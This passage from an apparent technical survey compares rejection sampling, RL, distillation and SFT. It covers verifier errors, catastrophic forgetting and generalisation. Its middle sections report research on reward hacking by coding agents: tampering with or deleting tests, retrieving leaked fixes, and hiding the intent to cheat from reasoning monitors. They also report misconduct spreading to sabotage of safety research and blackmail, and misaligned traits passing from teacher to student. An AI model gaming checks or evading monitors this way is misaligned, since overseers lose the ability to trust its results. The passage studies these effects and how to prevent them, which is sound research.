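Suppose the developer adds a check that catches each act of tampering with a probability of 80%. The base model's accepted attempts now consist of 0.30 real repairs and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 tampering, so filtering leaves tampering at 0.02/0.32 = 6.25%. Filtering keeps trajectories in proportion to their chance of acceptance. The tilted target instead depends on the exponential of the expected reward, which is 1 for a repair and 0.2 for tampering. Repairs gain on tampering by a factor of

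$$e^{(1-0.2)/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 2,981, and tampering falls to about 0.01%. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 4.95, and tampering falls to 5.0%, only slightly better than the 6.25% left by one round of filtering. A second round, on fresh attempts from the retrained model, would lower that 6.25% to 1.3%.

RL has this advantage only if the misses are random. Suppose instead that tampering takes five equally common forms, and the check always catches four and never catches the fifth. The check still catches 80% of the base model's tampering, but the fifth form earns as much reward as a real repair. Tilting at $\beta = 0.1$ then leaves the same 6.25% as filtering, and further rounds don't reduce it.

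| What the tests do | Tampering in the filtered target | Tampering in the tilted target, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all tampering | 25% | 25% |
| Catch each act with 80% probability | 6.25% | 0.01% |
| Always catch four ways in five, never the fifth | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Accept all tampering, reject 20% of real repairs at random | 29% | 71% |

On-policy distillation and SFT on the teacher's unfiltered trajectories don't use the tests, so the student learns to tamper at the teacher's 0.1% rate regardless of the tests' quality.

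### Correct work that the tests reject

Random rejections do little harm if they affect all passing attempts equally. If flaky tests reject 20% of the attempts they would otherwise accept, the filtered target stays the same and the developer only has to collect more attempts. In RL, the gap in expected reward between passing and failing shrinks to 0.8, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.125.

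The last row of the table is a worse case because tampering gets around the flaky tests. An agent that replaces a test with one that always passes gets a reward of 1 every time, while a real repair gets 0.8 on average. Filtering raises tampering slightly, to 29%, but the tilted target raises it to 71%. RL with no KL penalty would favour tampering in every attempt.

If a verifier consistently rejects one way of solving a task, training can remove it from the agent's behaviour. If the tests reject every fix that follows a blind edit, rejection sampling drops those fixes, and a third of the remaining accepted trajectories contain tampering. RL also gives the rejected fixes a negative advantage. If the verifier rejects every attempt at a task, only distillation can still train the model on that task.

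### Random errors

Let $\rho_+$ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt and $\rho_-$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. If the errors depend on nothing else, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Adding the constant $\rho_+$ to every reward doesn't change the tilted target. When $J$ is positive, the target is therefore the one that a perfect verifier would give with $\beta/J$ in place of $\beta$.

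Filtering is more sensitive to false acceptances, especially on hard tasks. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts and rejects 5% of correct ones, about five wrong attempts are accepted for every correct one. Filtering therefore raises the success rate only to 16%. For the same task and verifier, the tilted target at $\beta = 0.1$ has a success rate of 98.8%.

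Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the same threshold for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* and tested it with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory, which leaves out the KL penalty, predicts that when $J$ is positive, noise slows learning without lowering the final accuracy. Real training runs end before accuracy reaches that final level. In Gupta and Joshi's results for $J = 0.3$, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

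Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped test results while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 374 short Python problems. In the main experiment, they inverted the results of whole groups of attempts. The model's average score on held-out problems stayed within 1 point of the clean run when they inverted up to 20% of groups. It was 2 points lower at 30% and much lower from 40%. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so when a fraction $p$ of groups is inverted, the average update before clipping is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one. Flipping the results of individual attempts did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of only 10%. These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for inverting 20% of groups allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

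They also replaced the tests with a language-model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Unlike random errors, a judge's errors depend on what the answer looks like.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using verifiers with deliberate blind spots. One verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" blind spot and 0.6% with the "python" one. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum, but to get "python" into its answers, the model learned to write imitation program code followed by an invented result.

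A verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much harm it did. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm. False rejections mostly caused delays. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to repeat words in a way that evaded the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

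Weak tests that developers actually use can be less harmful than these artificial blind spots. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python problems. One was rewarded for passing each problem's original tests (about three), the other for passing about a hundred additional ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on held-out problems. About half of the programs that passed the weak tests and failed the additional ones were actually wrong. Their share didn't grow during training, so the model apparently kept making its old mistakes and didn't learn to exploit the tests. The runs lasted 400 steps, and the model wrote short programs and couldn't edit the tests or search for a solution.

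### Reward hacking by coding agents

Agents have more ways to earn reward without doing the intended task, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a success signal, but focuses on agents that find the answer in their environment. Developers usually build a training task by copying a project's full repository and resetting it to the version before a fix, which can leave the fix in the project's history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training the MiMo model, adds that leftover build files can reveal the fix, and that agents sometimes download the corrected source code.

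RL can turn such shortcuts into habits. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team at Alibaba (2026) removed later changes from project histories, disabled network access where tasks didn't need it, then reviewed an agent's attempts. The agent resolved 60% of issues overall. Attempts in which it tampered with tests succeeded 47% of the time, and those in which it retrieved a leaked solution succeeded 72%. The agent may have tampered mainly on hard tasks, so these figures don't measure the effect of each behaviour. But RL reinforces whatever accompanies success, which here included retrieving leaked solutions.

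In a separate comparison, an agent trained with RL and no further safeguards passed the tests on 69% of issues across three benchmarks, but 29 of those 69 points came from attempts that a monitor flagged as hacking. When the monitor also penalised suspicious actions during training, the pass rate fell to 61%, with less than 1 point from flagged attempts, so unflagged passes rose from 40% to 61%. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the agent that cheated more. However, the monitor was used in both training and measurement, so cheating that it can't recognise would count as clean.

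A small amount of cheating in the SFT data can be enough for a model to learn to cheat during later RL. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. The teacher, o4-mini, occasionally rewrote the test when it couldn't solve the puzzle. The researchers kept the 15,599 attempts that passed, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. Six of eight models didn't learn to cheat when trained with RL alone. After SFT on the teacher's data, two of those six reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90% during RL. Another of the six, Llama-3.1-8B, almost never cheated.

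Cheating can grow from such a low rate because it works every time. Suppose a model cheats in 1.2% of attempts and always passes, while its honest attempts pass half the time and training can't improve them. One round of filtering raises cheating only to 2.4%, but the tilted target at $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 64%. The problem is worst when honest attempts rarely pass. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, found frequent cheating in a smaller model that struggled with the task. The paper suggests that cheating attempts were probably the only ones that earned a reward.

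### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model can carry the habit over to new tasks. After RL on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on a standard programming benchmark, up from 4% before fine-tuning. It had learned from the SFT data to rewrite the tests, but on the benchmark it mostly copied expected outputs into its code. Another language model judged which solutions were cheating, and its judgments agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

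In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much broader effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but the other misconduct didn't appear. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the study and replicates its main result.

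Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems that had incorrect tests and came with hints about how to cheat. They then tested the model in unrelated situations, such as one where it could blackmail someone to block a new monitoring system. Misalignment rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment scores close to those of models that never cheated.

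They also tried to prevent the effect before RL by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model expressed this view when asked, but after RL it was more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Inoculation prompting isn't fully reliable either, because another replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it. These results are evidence that cheating can spread into other misconduct, but the experiments used deliberate loopholes and hints, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary training.

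### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation avoids the verifier's mistakes but can pass on the teacher's. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on them. The student came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them, an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), it happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so an update that makes the student more like the teacher on one kind of text can also make it more like the teacher on others.

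*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also happens in on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the text. Teachers were trained to give harmful answers on narrow topics, such as medical advice, and then scored a student's answers to harmless questions. Teacher and student both started from Llama-3.1-8B. After distillation, 67.2% of the student's test answers were coherent but misaligned, up from 6.7%. The share was 57.6% after SFT on the teacher's filtered answers, and 83.3% for the teachers themselves.

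Removing misaligned answers from the student's training text didn't prevent the transfer. The choice of questions had a larger effect. The harmless questions included requests for advice, which partly resembled what the teachers had learned. When the student answered maths problems instead, misalignment reached only 24.5%, still well above the starting level.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found similar transfer of animal preferences in models with 160 million parameters. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and software filtered out mentions of the animal. The preference transferred even between models with different initial weights or architectures. The transfer happened partly because the teacher gave animal words a higher probability even in unrelated text. In a version that compared only the teacher's ten most likely tokens,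 leaving animal names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it. Neither experiment involved agents, so we don't yet know whether a tendency to tamper with tests would transfer through tasks that have no tests.

### Is a teacher's score "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines Lab called the reverse KL "unhackable", with the qualification that low values correspond to desirable behaviour "from the teacher model's point of view". With that qualification, the claim holds for the exact reverse KL over whole trajectories, because it is zero only when the student matches the teacher.

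The guarantee covers only the student's resemblance to the teacher. If the teacher learned to tamper because its tests accepted tampering, distillation can pass that behaviour on to a student that never encountered those tests. The guarantee also doesn't cover the usual shortcut of crediting each token only with its own score, which can lead to the repetitive answers described earlier.

### Repairs in training

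A developer can look for a verifier's mistakes before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) generates test cases and searches for wrong answers that a verifier accepts and a stricter one rejects. In the experiment with weak Python tests, a similar audit used 16 solutions per problem from the model before training. The problems it flagged were largely the ones where the model later earned undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of those rewards.

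Using several verifiers helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of tampering let only 4% of it through, which would lower tampering's share of the filtered target to 1.3%. If both checks miss the same tricks, the second adds nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models, used together as judges, were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Requiring work to pass every check also rejects more correct work. Two independent checks that each wrongly reject 5% of correct work will together reject almost 10%.

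An accurate but resource-intensive verifier can help even if the developer uses it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct verifier on every tenth training step was enough to overcome most of the plateaus, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by the "python" blind spot.

Audits of accepted trajectories can find cheating that the tests miss. If 1.2% of accepted trajectories involve cheating, a random sample of 250 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Khalifa and colleagues got the best results by removing all the cheating trajectories before SFT. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles legitimately.

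Penalties during RL also worked, and larger ones worked better. If honest attempts pass half the time, cheating earns more reward on average until the penalty brings its reward below 0.5. Telling the model not to edit the tests reduced cheating faster, but with the strictest wording, the honest success rate also fell to zero.

Audits need repeating because a model can find new shortcuts as it improves. The Qwen Team regularly had an AI reviewer examine recent attempts and added any new form of cheating to the monitor's list. Penalties can also teach a model to hide its cheating. Khalifa and colleagues describe earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which a coding agent kept cheating but learned to leave its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning. A monitor that checks commands and file changes is less vulnerable to this than one that relies on the agent's reasoning.

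## Effects on abilities outside the training task

An agent that learns to fix bugs may get worse at following instructions, refusing harmful requests or recalling facts, even if its training data had nothing to do with them. This can happen because the agent uses the same weights for all these tasks. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. They measure it by running benchmarks unrelated to the training task before and after training.

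### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets after SFT and after RL when both reach the same performance on a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, which required writing correct calls to a set of tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For the language model, RL meant GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. SFT used the same prompts, with solutions from stronger models for maths and chemistry. They measured the language model's forgetting on six benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming.

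The study trained dozens of models with each method, because a single learning rate or batch size could favour one of them, and compared the best trade-offs between performance on new and old tasks. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more on the old ones. The difference was greatest in maths, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on the old tasks. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old abilities at first but lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off on the chemistry questions.

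The best predictor of forgetting was the distance between the base model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi_\theta$ on prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

A developer can compute this KL without knowing which old abilities are at risk. Shenfeld and colleagues studied it most closely in a toy task, where a small network sees a handwritten digit and can answer with any odd digit if the one shown is odd, or any even digit if it is even. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of that ability it lost. A curve based on the KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the toy network's weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

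RL may cause less forgetting than SFT because the model learns from its own attempts, because it learns from failures, or both. To separate these explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model on the chemistry questions with two further methods. The first, RL that gave failed attempts no weight, amounts to rejection sampling with fresh attempts at every step, and it caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. The second, SimPO, contrasted correct and incorrect answers written by other models, and it caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. On this task, then, forgetting depended on whether the model learned from its own attempts, not on whether it learned from failures.

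If distance from the original model determines forgetting, SFT on the right data should do as well as RL. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which always-correct labels were closest to the network's original predictions. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. In another toy experiment, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. They didn't test SFT on ideal data in a language model.

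### Why a model's own attempts may lead to a nearby solution

Many policies can solve the same task, and some are much closer to the base model than others. In the bug-fixing example, the filtered target always passes the tests and has a KL of 0.92 from the base model, averaged over the new policy's behaviour. A policy that always reads the file and fixes the bug also always passes, but its KL is $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.61. If an expert always fixed the bug in a way that the base model uses once in a thousand attempts, the KL would be 6.91. SFT pulls the model towards whichever solution the expert uses. RL can only reinforce solutions that the model already produces, so it tends to reach one close to the base model.

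Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting point, but the proof requires a family of policies with a simple geometry, which neural networks generally don't have. In practice, RL can move a model further from its starting point than necessary. In Kruszewski and colleagues' theorem-proving experiment, a model trained with GRPO stopped finding proofs that the closest successful policy would still have found.

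*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two methods on science questions and found that RL preserved more of the internal circuits behind earlier abilities. RL also learned the new task more slowly, so some of its apparent advantage may come from changing the model less at each step.

### How well distance predicts forgetting

Later tests have only partly confirmed the link between KL and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation when two models were trained on one dataset, but often a negative one when they were trained on another. Each correlation is based on only six trained models.

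Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, provide a larger test. They trained five base models on about 50,000 maths problems and measured accuracy on maths and on seven other benchmarks. In some runs, the teacher for on-policy distillation was a copy of the student that had already gone through SFT or RL. The table shows changes in percentage points from the base model:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, other | Qwen3-8B, maths | Qwen3-8B, other |
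|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.79 | −4.50 | +16.00 | −2.83 |
| RL | +6.48 | +0.23 | +14.07 | +0.75 |
| Distillation from the SFT model | +2.21 | −2.72 | +13.02 | −4.14 |
| Distillation from the RL model | +6.17 | −0.24 | +14.16 | +0.75 |
| Distillation from a 14B base model | −0.76 | −1.29 | +0.24 | −1.05 |

In all three kinds of distillation, the student generated its own attempts. Students of RL-trained teachers kept their other abilities, but students of SFT-trained teachers lost some, so on-policy data alone doesn't prevent forgetting.

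The last row also counts against the idea that distance on the new task determines forgetting. By a measure related to KL, distillation from the larger base model changed Qwen3-8B's predictions on maths about a sixth as much as RL did, but it caused more forgetting. It changed predictions on the other benchmarks more than twice as much as RL did. Across the experiments, change on the other benchmarks predicted forgetting more consistently than change on maths. This link is less surprising, because Xu and colleagues measured the change on the same benchmarks they used to measure forgetting. It is also less useful, because a developer has to know in advance which abilities to check.

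Nie found another mismatch in a small study that trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on school-level maths (GSM8K) and measured forgetting with tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). The aggressive SFT run used a high learning rate and five passes over the data. "Drift" is how much the trained model's wording differs from the base model's.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Drift |
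|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% | – |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% | 0.0096 |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% | 0.0109 |
| Distillation from the mild SFT model | 51.2% | 29.0% | 43.4% | 0.0147 |
| Distillation from the aggressive SFT model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% | 0.0109 |
| RL | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% | 0.0110 |

The aggressive SFT model, its student and the RL model drifted equally far, but the SFT model forgot much more than the other two. Another model drifted furthest but forgot little. This doesn't refute the result of Shenfeld and colleagues, because the measure of drift used here is based on wording and can miss changes that KL would detect.

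The student of the aggressive SFT model also beat its teacher on all three tests. Nie argues that a teacher can give good advice on the histories a student produces, even if the teacher produces bad ones when it works alone. But the student's GSM8K score was only 1.8 points above the base model's, and its other two scores fell between the base model's and the teacher's. A student that started from the base model and moved only part of the way towards the teacher would have similar scores. The student's 4.6-point lead over the teacher on GSM8K is also within the margin of error, which is about 6 points for a test of 500 questions. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests the test had that many.

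In this study, distillation worked when the teacher wrote short continuations from the student's histories and the student trained on them with the SFT loss. This is closer to DAgger than to the usual token-level scoring. When Nie instead trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for one next token at a time, GSM8K accuracy fell to 4%.

### Fine-tuning a model on its own samples

SFT can degrade a model's existing abilities even when the training data comes from the model itself rather than from other models. Thinking Machines Lab had Qwen3-32B answer a broad set of chat prompts, then fine-tuned it on its own unfiltered answers. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate.

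A possible explanation is that random drift soon moves the model away from the version that generated the fixed dataset, and the errors then accumulate. On-policy distillation from a frozen copy avoids this because the student continually generates new text and the teacher corrects drift as it appears.

The lab used this to repair a model that had forgotten. It wanted Qwen3-8B to learn the company's internal documents and still follow instructions:

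| Training | Questions about documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Qwen3-8B itself wrote the answers in the chat data, which preserved its behaviour better than answers from Qwen3-32B did. But no mixture of documents and chat data fully preserved instruction following. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B on chat prompts then restored most of the lost ability without removing what the model had learned from the documents. This method can restore only abilities that an earlier version of the model had and that the developer's prompts exercise.

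A model's own samples can therefore be useful when mixed with other training data, even if training on them alone can be harmful. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) added text that the base model had generated without a prompt to the training data, and found that it could replace real pretraining data in preventing forgetting. Keeping the trained model's token probabilities close to the base model's on this text worked best, and ordinary next-token training on it was only slightly worse. Those experiments used a low learning rate, which may be why they didn't show the drift the lab observed.

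*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains why such a mixture matters for SFT. Suppose a model has an old behaviour and a new one. If the data contain only the new behaviour, the SFT optimum gives the old one zero probability. If 20% of the data show the old behaviour, the optimum gives it 20% probability. RL with a KL penalty can keep the old behaviour without such data, but the RL target in this analysis explicitly includes that behaviour, so the result partly follows from the assumption.

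### Learning rate and training data

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that many comparisons exaggerate how much SFT forgets because researchers choose settings only for performance on the new task. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to select tools and fill in their arguments. Lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points, or one of the 97 test questions, but preserved 9.27 points on earlier abilities. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on general-knowledge questions, the milder SFT matched GRPO's score with essentially no forgetting.

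They also compared SFT with on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that can see the demonstration. When they chose settings to do well on both new and old abilities, SFT gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on old abilities, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On legal questions, SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When they allowed at most 3 points of forgetting, SFT gained 7.3 points on legal questions and self-distillation gained 18.5. Careful tuning therefore removed SFT's disadvantage on some tasks but not all.

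Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size, so poor tuning can't be the whole explanation for their result. The two studies used different models and somewhat different benchmarks, and their results still conflict on how much a model has to forget when it is trained on chemistry questions with SFT.

A more controlled experiment supports the view that the learning rate is important. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 1-billion-parameter student. They separately varied the learning rate, the direction of the KL divergence, and whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. At the lower learning rate, average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Who wrote the text made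 much less difference. With the forward KL, accuracy on the new task was about as high at the lower rate as at the higher one.

Lowering the learning rate can also keep a model from learning the new task. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) describes a model that was trained to label the grammatical structure of sentences. The lowest rate tested avoided severe forgetting only by preventing the model from learning to do this. That rate was still higher than any that Piskorz and colleagues tried, so a lower rate with longer training might have taught the task without severe forgetting.

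The data can matter as much as the settings. Karan and colleagues, who had the base model repeatedly resample expert solutions, came close to testing ideal data in language models, since their target closely resembles the ideal labels in the toy task. On five benchmarks of earlier abilities, Karan and colleagues report these averages:

| Training | After chemistry | After medicine |
|---|---|---|
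| None | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| SFT on expert solutions | 52.0% | 35.3% |
| SFT on solutions rewritten once | 55.8% | 51.2% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 56.8% | 50.1% |
| SFT on resampled solutions | 58.6% | 51.6% |

After training on chemistry, the resampled data removed most of the forgetting, and SFT caused less forgetting than the on-policy method. After training on medicine, a single rewrite produced nearly all of the improvement, but scores still fell by at least 8 points with every method.

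A mismatch between student and teacher seems to increase forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model and a Qwen model on solutions from Qwen3-32B, and the Gemma model forgot across a broader range of tasks. The models also differed in size and earlier training, so the teacher's unfamiliar style may not be the only cause. Without tuning for retention, the losses can be very large. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the SFT models' general-ability scores fell by 33.2 points on average.

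### When RL and on-policy distillation forget

RL can also cause models to lose abilities outside the training task. *Continuous Context Management* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on the WebShop shopping tasks and found that its general abilities declined. Adding a distillation loss, with a teacher that saw the full history, substantially reduced the decline. The agent still scored 5.62 points below the original model on a common-sense benchmark, but only 1.03 points below it on general knowledge and 0.12 on instruction following. With an 8-billion-parameter model, distillation helped less, and GRPO without distillation did better on general knowledge.

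RL can also make a model lose abilities within the training task itself. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected successful attempts from RL runs and fine-tuned fresh models on them, either in their original order or shuffled. On maths, a 3-billion-parameter model finished 7.9 points below its best earlier performance with the original order and 3.6 points below with the shuffled attempts. RL keeps changing which problems and solutions the model practises, so later updates can overwrite earlier ones. Mixing in old successes reduced the forgetting in most of their settings.

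On-policy distillation can also damage abilities outside the training task. In *When Context Returns* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B did substantially worse on a separate safety test after on-policy distillation on medical questions. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) found that a student can match its teacher almost perfectly on the training task and still lose abilities outside it. A low distillation loss therefore does not show that the student has kept its other abilities.

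When the teacher takes some of an agent's turns, the direction of the KL divergence may affect how well the student keeps its other abilities. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, students of both sizes trained with the forward KL did worse than the original model on instruction following and open-ended chat. Training with the reverse KL preserved more of these abilities. Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered far more than the direction of the KL, but their students answered single questions and didn't use tools.

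The choice between SFT and RL evidently isn't the main influence on forgetting in every setting. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, forgetting differed by 3.5 to 4.7 points between SFT and RL for the models with at least 4 billion parameters. A fivefold change in learning rate made a difference of at least 10 points in experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, and changing the data made a difference of 6.6 to 16.3 points in experiments by Karan and colleagues. These figures aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks differ. RL's advantage is that it often stays close to the base model without special data or tuning.

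Developers can check for forgetting with a small number of tests. Joshi and colleagues used their chemistry experiments to pick three of their nine tests, covering general knowledge, maths and the refusal of harmful requests. On the other two tasks, these three tests led to the same choice of settings as all nine. Forgetting showed up mainly in tasks where the model had to write code, solutions or refusals, and much less in multiple-choice tests. For an agent, tests of instruction following and tool use are therefore likely to reveal more forgetting than a knowledge quiz.

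### Memorising and generalising

Whether a model keeps its old abilities is a separate question from how far a new skill carries over to unfamiliar problems. Chu and colleagues (2025) studied the second question using synthetic tasks and stated their conclusion in the title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that many studies in this debate used demonstrations without long written reasoning, solutions of uneven quality, or small and early models. Some also measured the loss of old abilities when their claims were about new ones.

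SFT's failures came partly from training prompts that all used the same wording. For example, a model trained only on a card game in which a jack counts as 10 might keep counting it as 10 when a new prompt says 11. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that varied prompts taught models to follow changed instructions. Demonstrations with written reasoning helped with harder problems, such as larger puzzle grids. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's tests.

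Comparisons between RL and SFT can also be unfair when the two methods use different amounts of data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did as well as RL on maths but worse on the other tests. However, SFT used only one correct solution per problem, while RL used eight attempts.

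They then increased the SFT data in stages. With as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL on the other tests. It matched RL when they also added about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to equal RL's total number of attempts. The larger datasets contained more of the rarely used solution methods, and the trained models used those methods more often on the new tasks. SFT performed best, and outperformed RL, when 90% of the solutions came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger one. A developer would have to run RL first to obtain that mixture.

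Some of the differences probably reflect answer format more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the model trained on one solution per problem from the stronger model 1.1%. Random guessing would score roughly 10%, so 1.1% suggests the scoring software often couldn't find an answer in the expected form.

On-policy data may still help a skill carry over to harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues found that students trained on their own attempts did better on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle than students trained on the teacher's attempts, whether training used forward or reverse KL divergence. The advantage didn't reliably last through later RL.

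## Using the methods in sequence

Developers of recent agents usually apply several of these methods in turn because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, each can contribute something different. Fine-tuning on outside demonstrations can make useful behaviour likely enough to occur, RL improves behaviour that already occurs, and distillation preserves behaviour or moves it from one model to another.

### Why RL usually needs a fine-tuned start

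RL can't reinforce an action that the model never samples. At a pass rate of 1%, only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, so most groups give GRPO no signal. At a pass rate of 20%, 83% of groups contain both successes and failures.

Fine-tuning before RL also changes RL's target. Suppose a base model solves a hard task 1% of the time, a teacher solves it 60% of the time, and SFT on the teacher's trajectories raises the base model, now the student, to 20%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the tilted target has a pass rate of 6.9% if RL starts from the base model and 65% if it starts from the student. The student can overtake its teacher because RL rewards it for solving the task rather than for imitating the teacher.

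In *ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026), for example, a 0.6-billion-parameter model succeeded in 0.78% of ALFWorld tasks before training and only 30.5% after GRPO, compared with 76.6% after on-policy distillation. But RL can still work from a low starting rate. A 4-billion-parameter model also started at 0.78% in WebShop, and GRPO raised it to 82.0%. Perhaps it first failed for a simple reason, such as badly formatted actions, that RL could correct after a few successes.

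Developers can also choose tasks to suit the model. *GLM-4.5* (2025) notes that very hard problems early in RL often produce batches in which every reward is 0, and that easy problems later produce batches in which every reward is 1. *GLM-5* (2026) reports using groups of 32 attempts for RL on reasoning tasks. If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts, a group of 32 has a 27.5% chance of containing at least one success.

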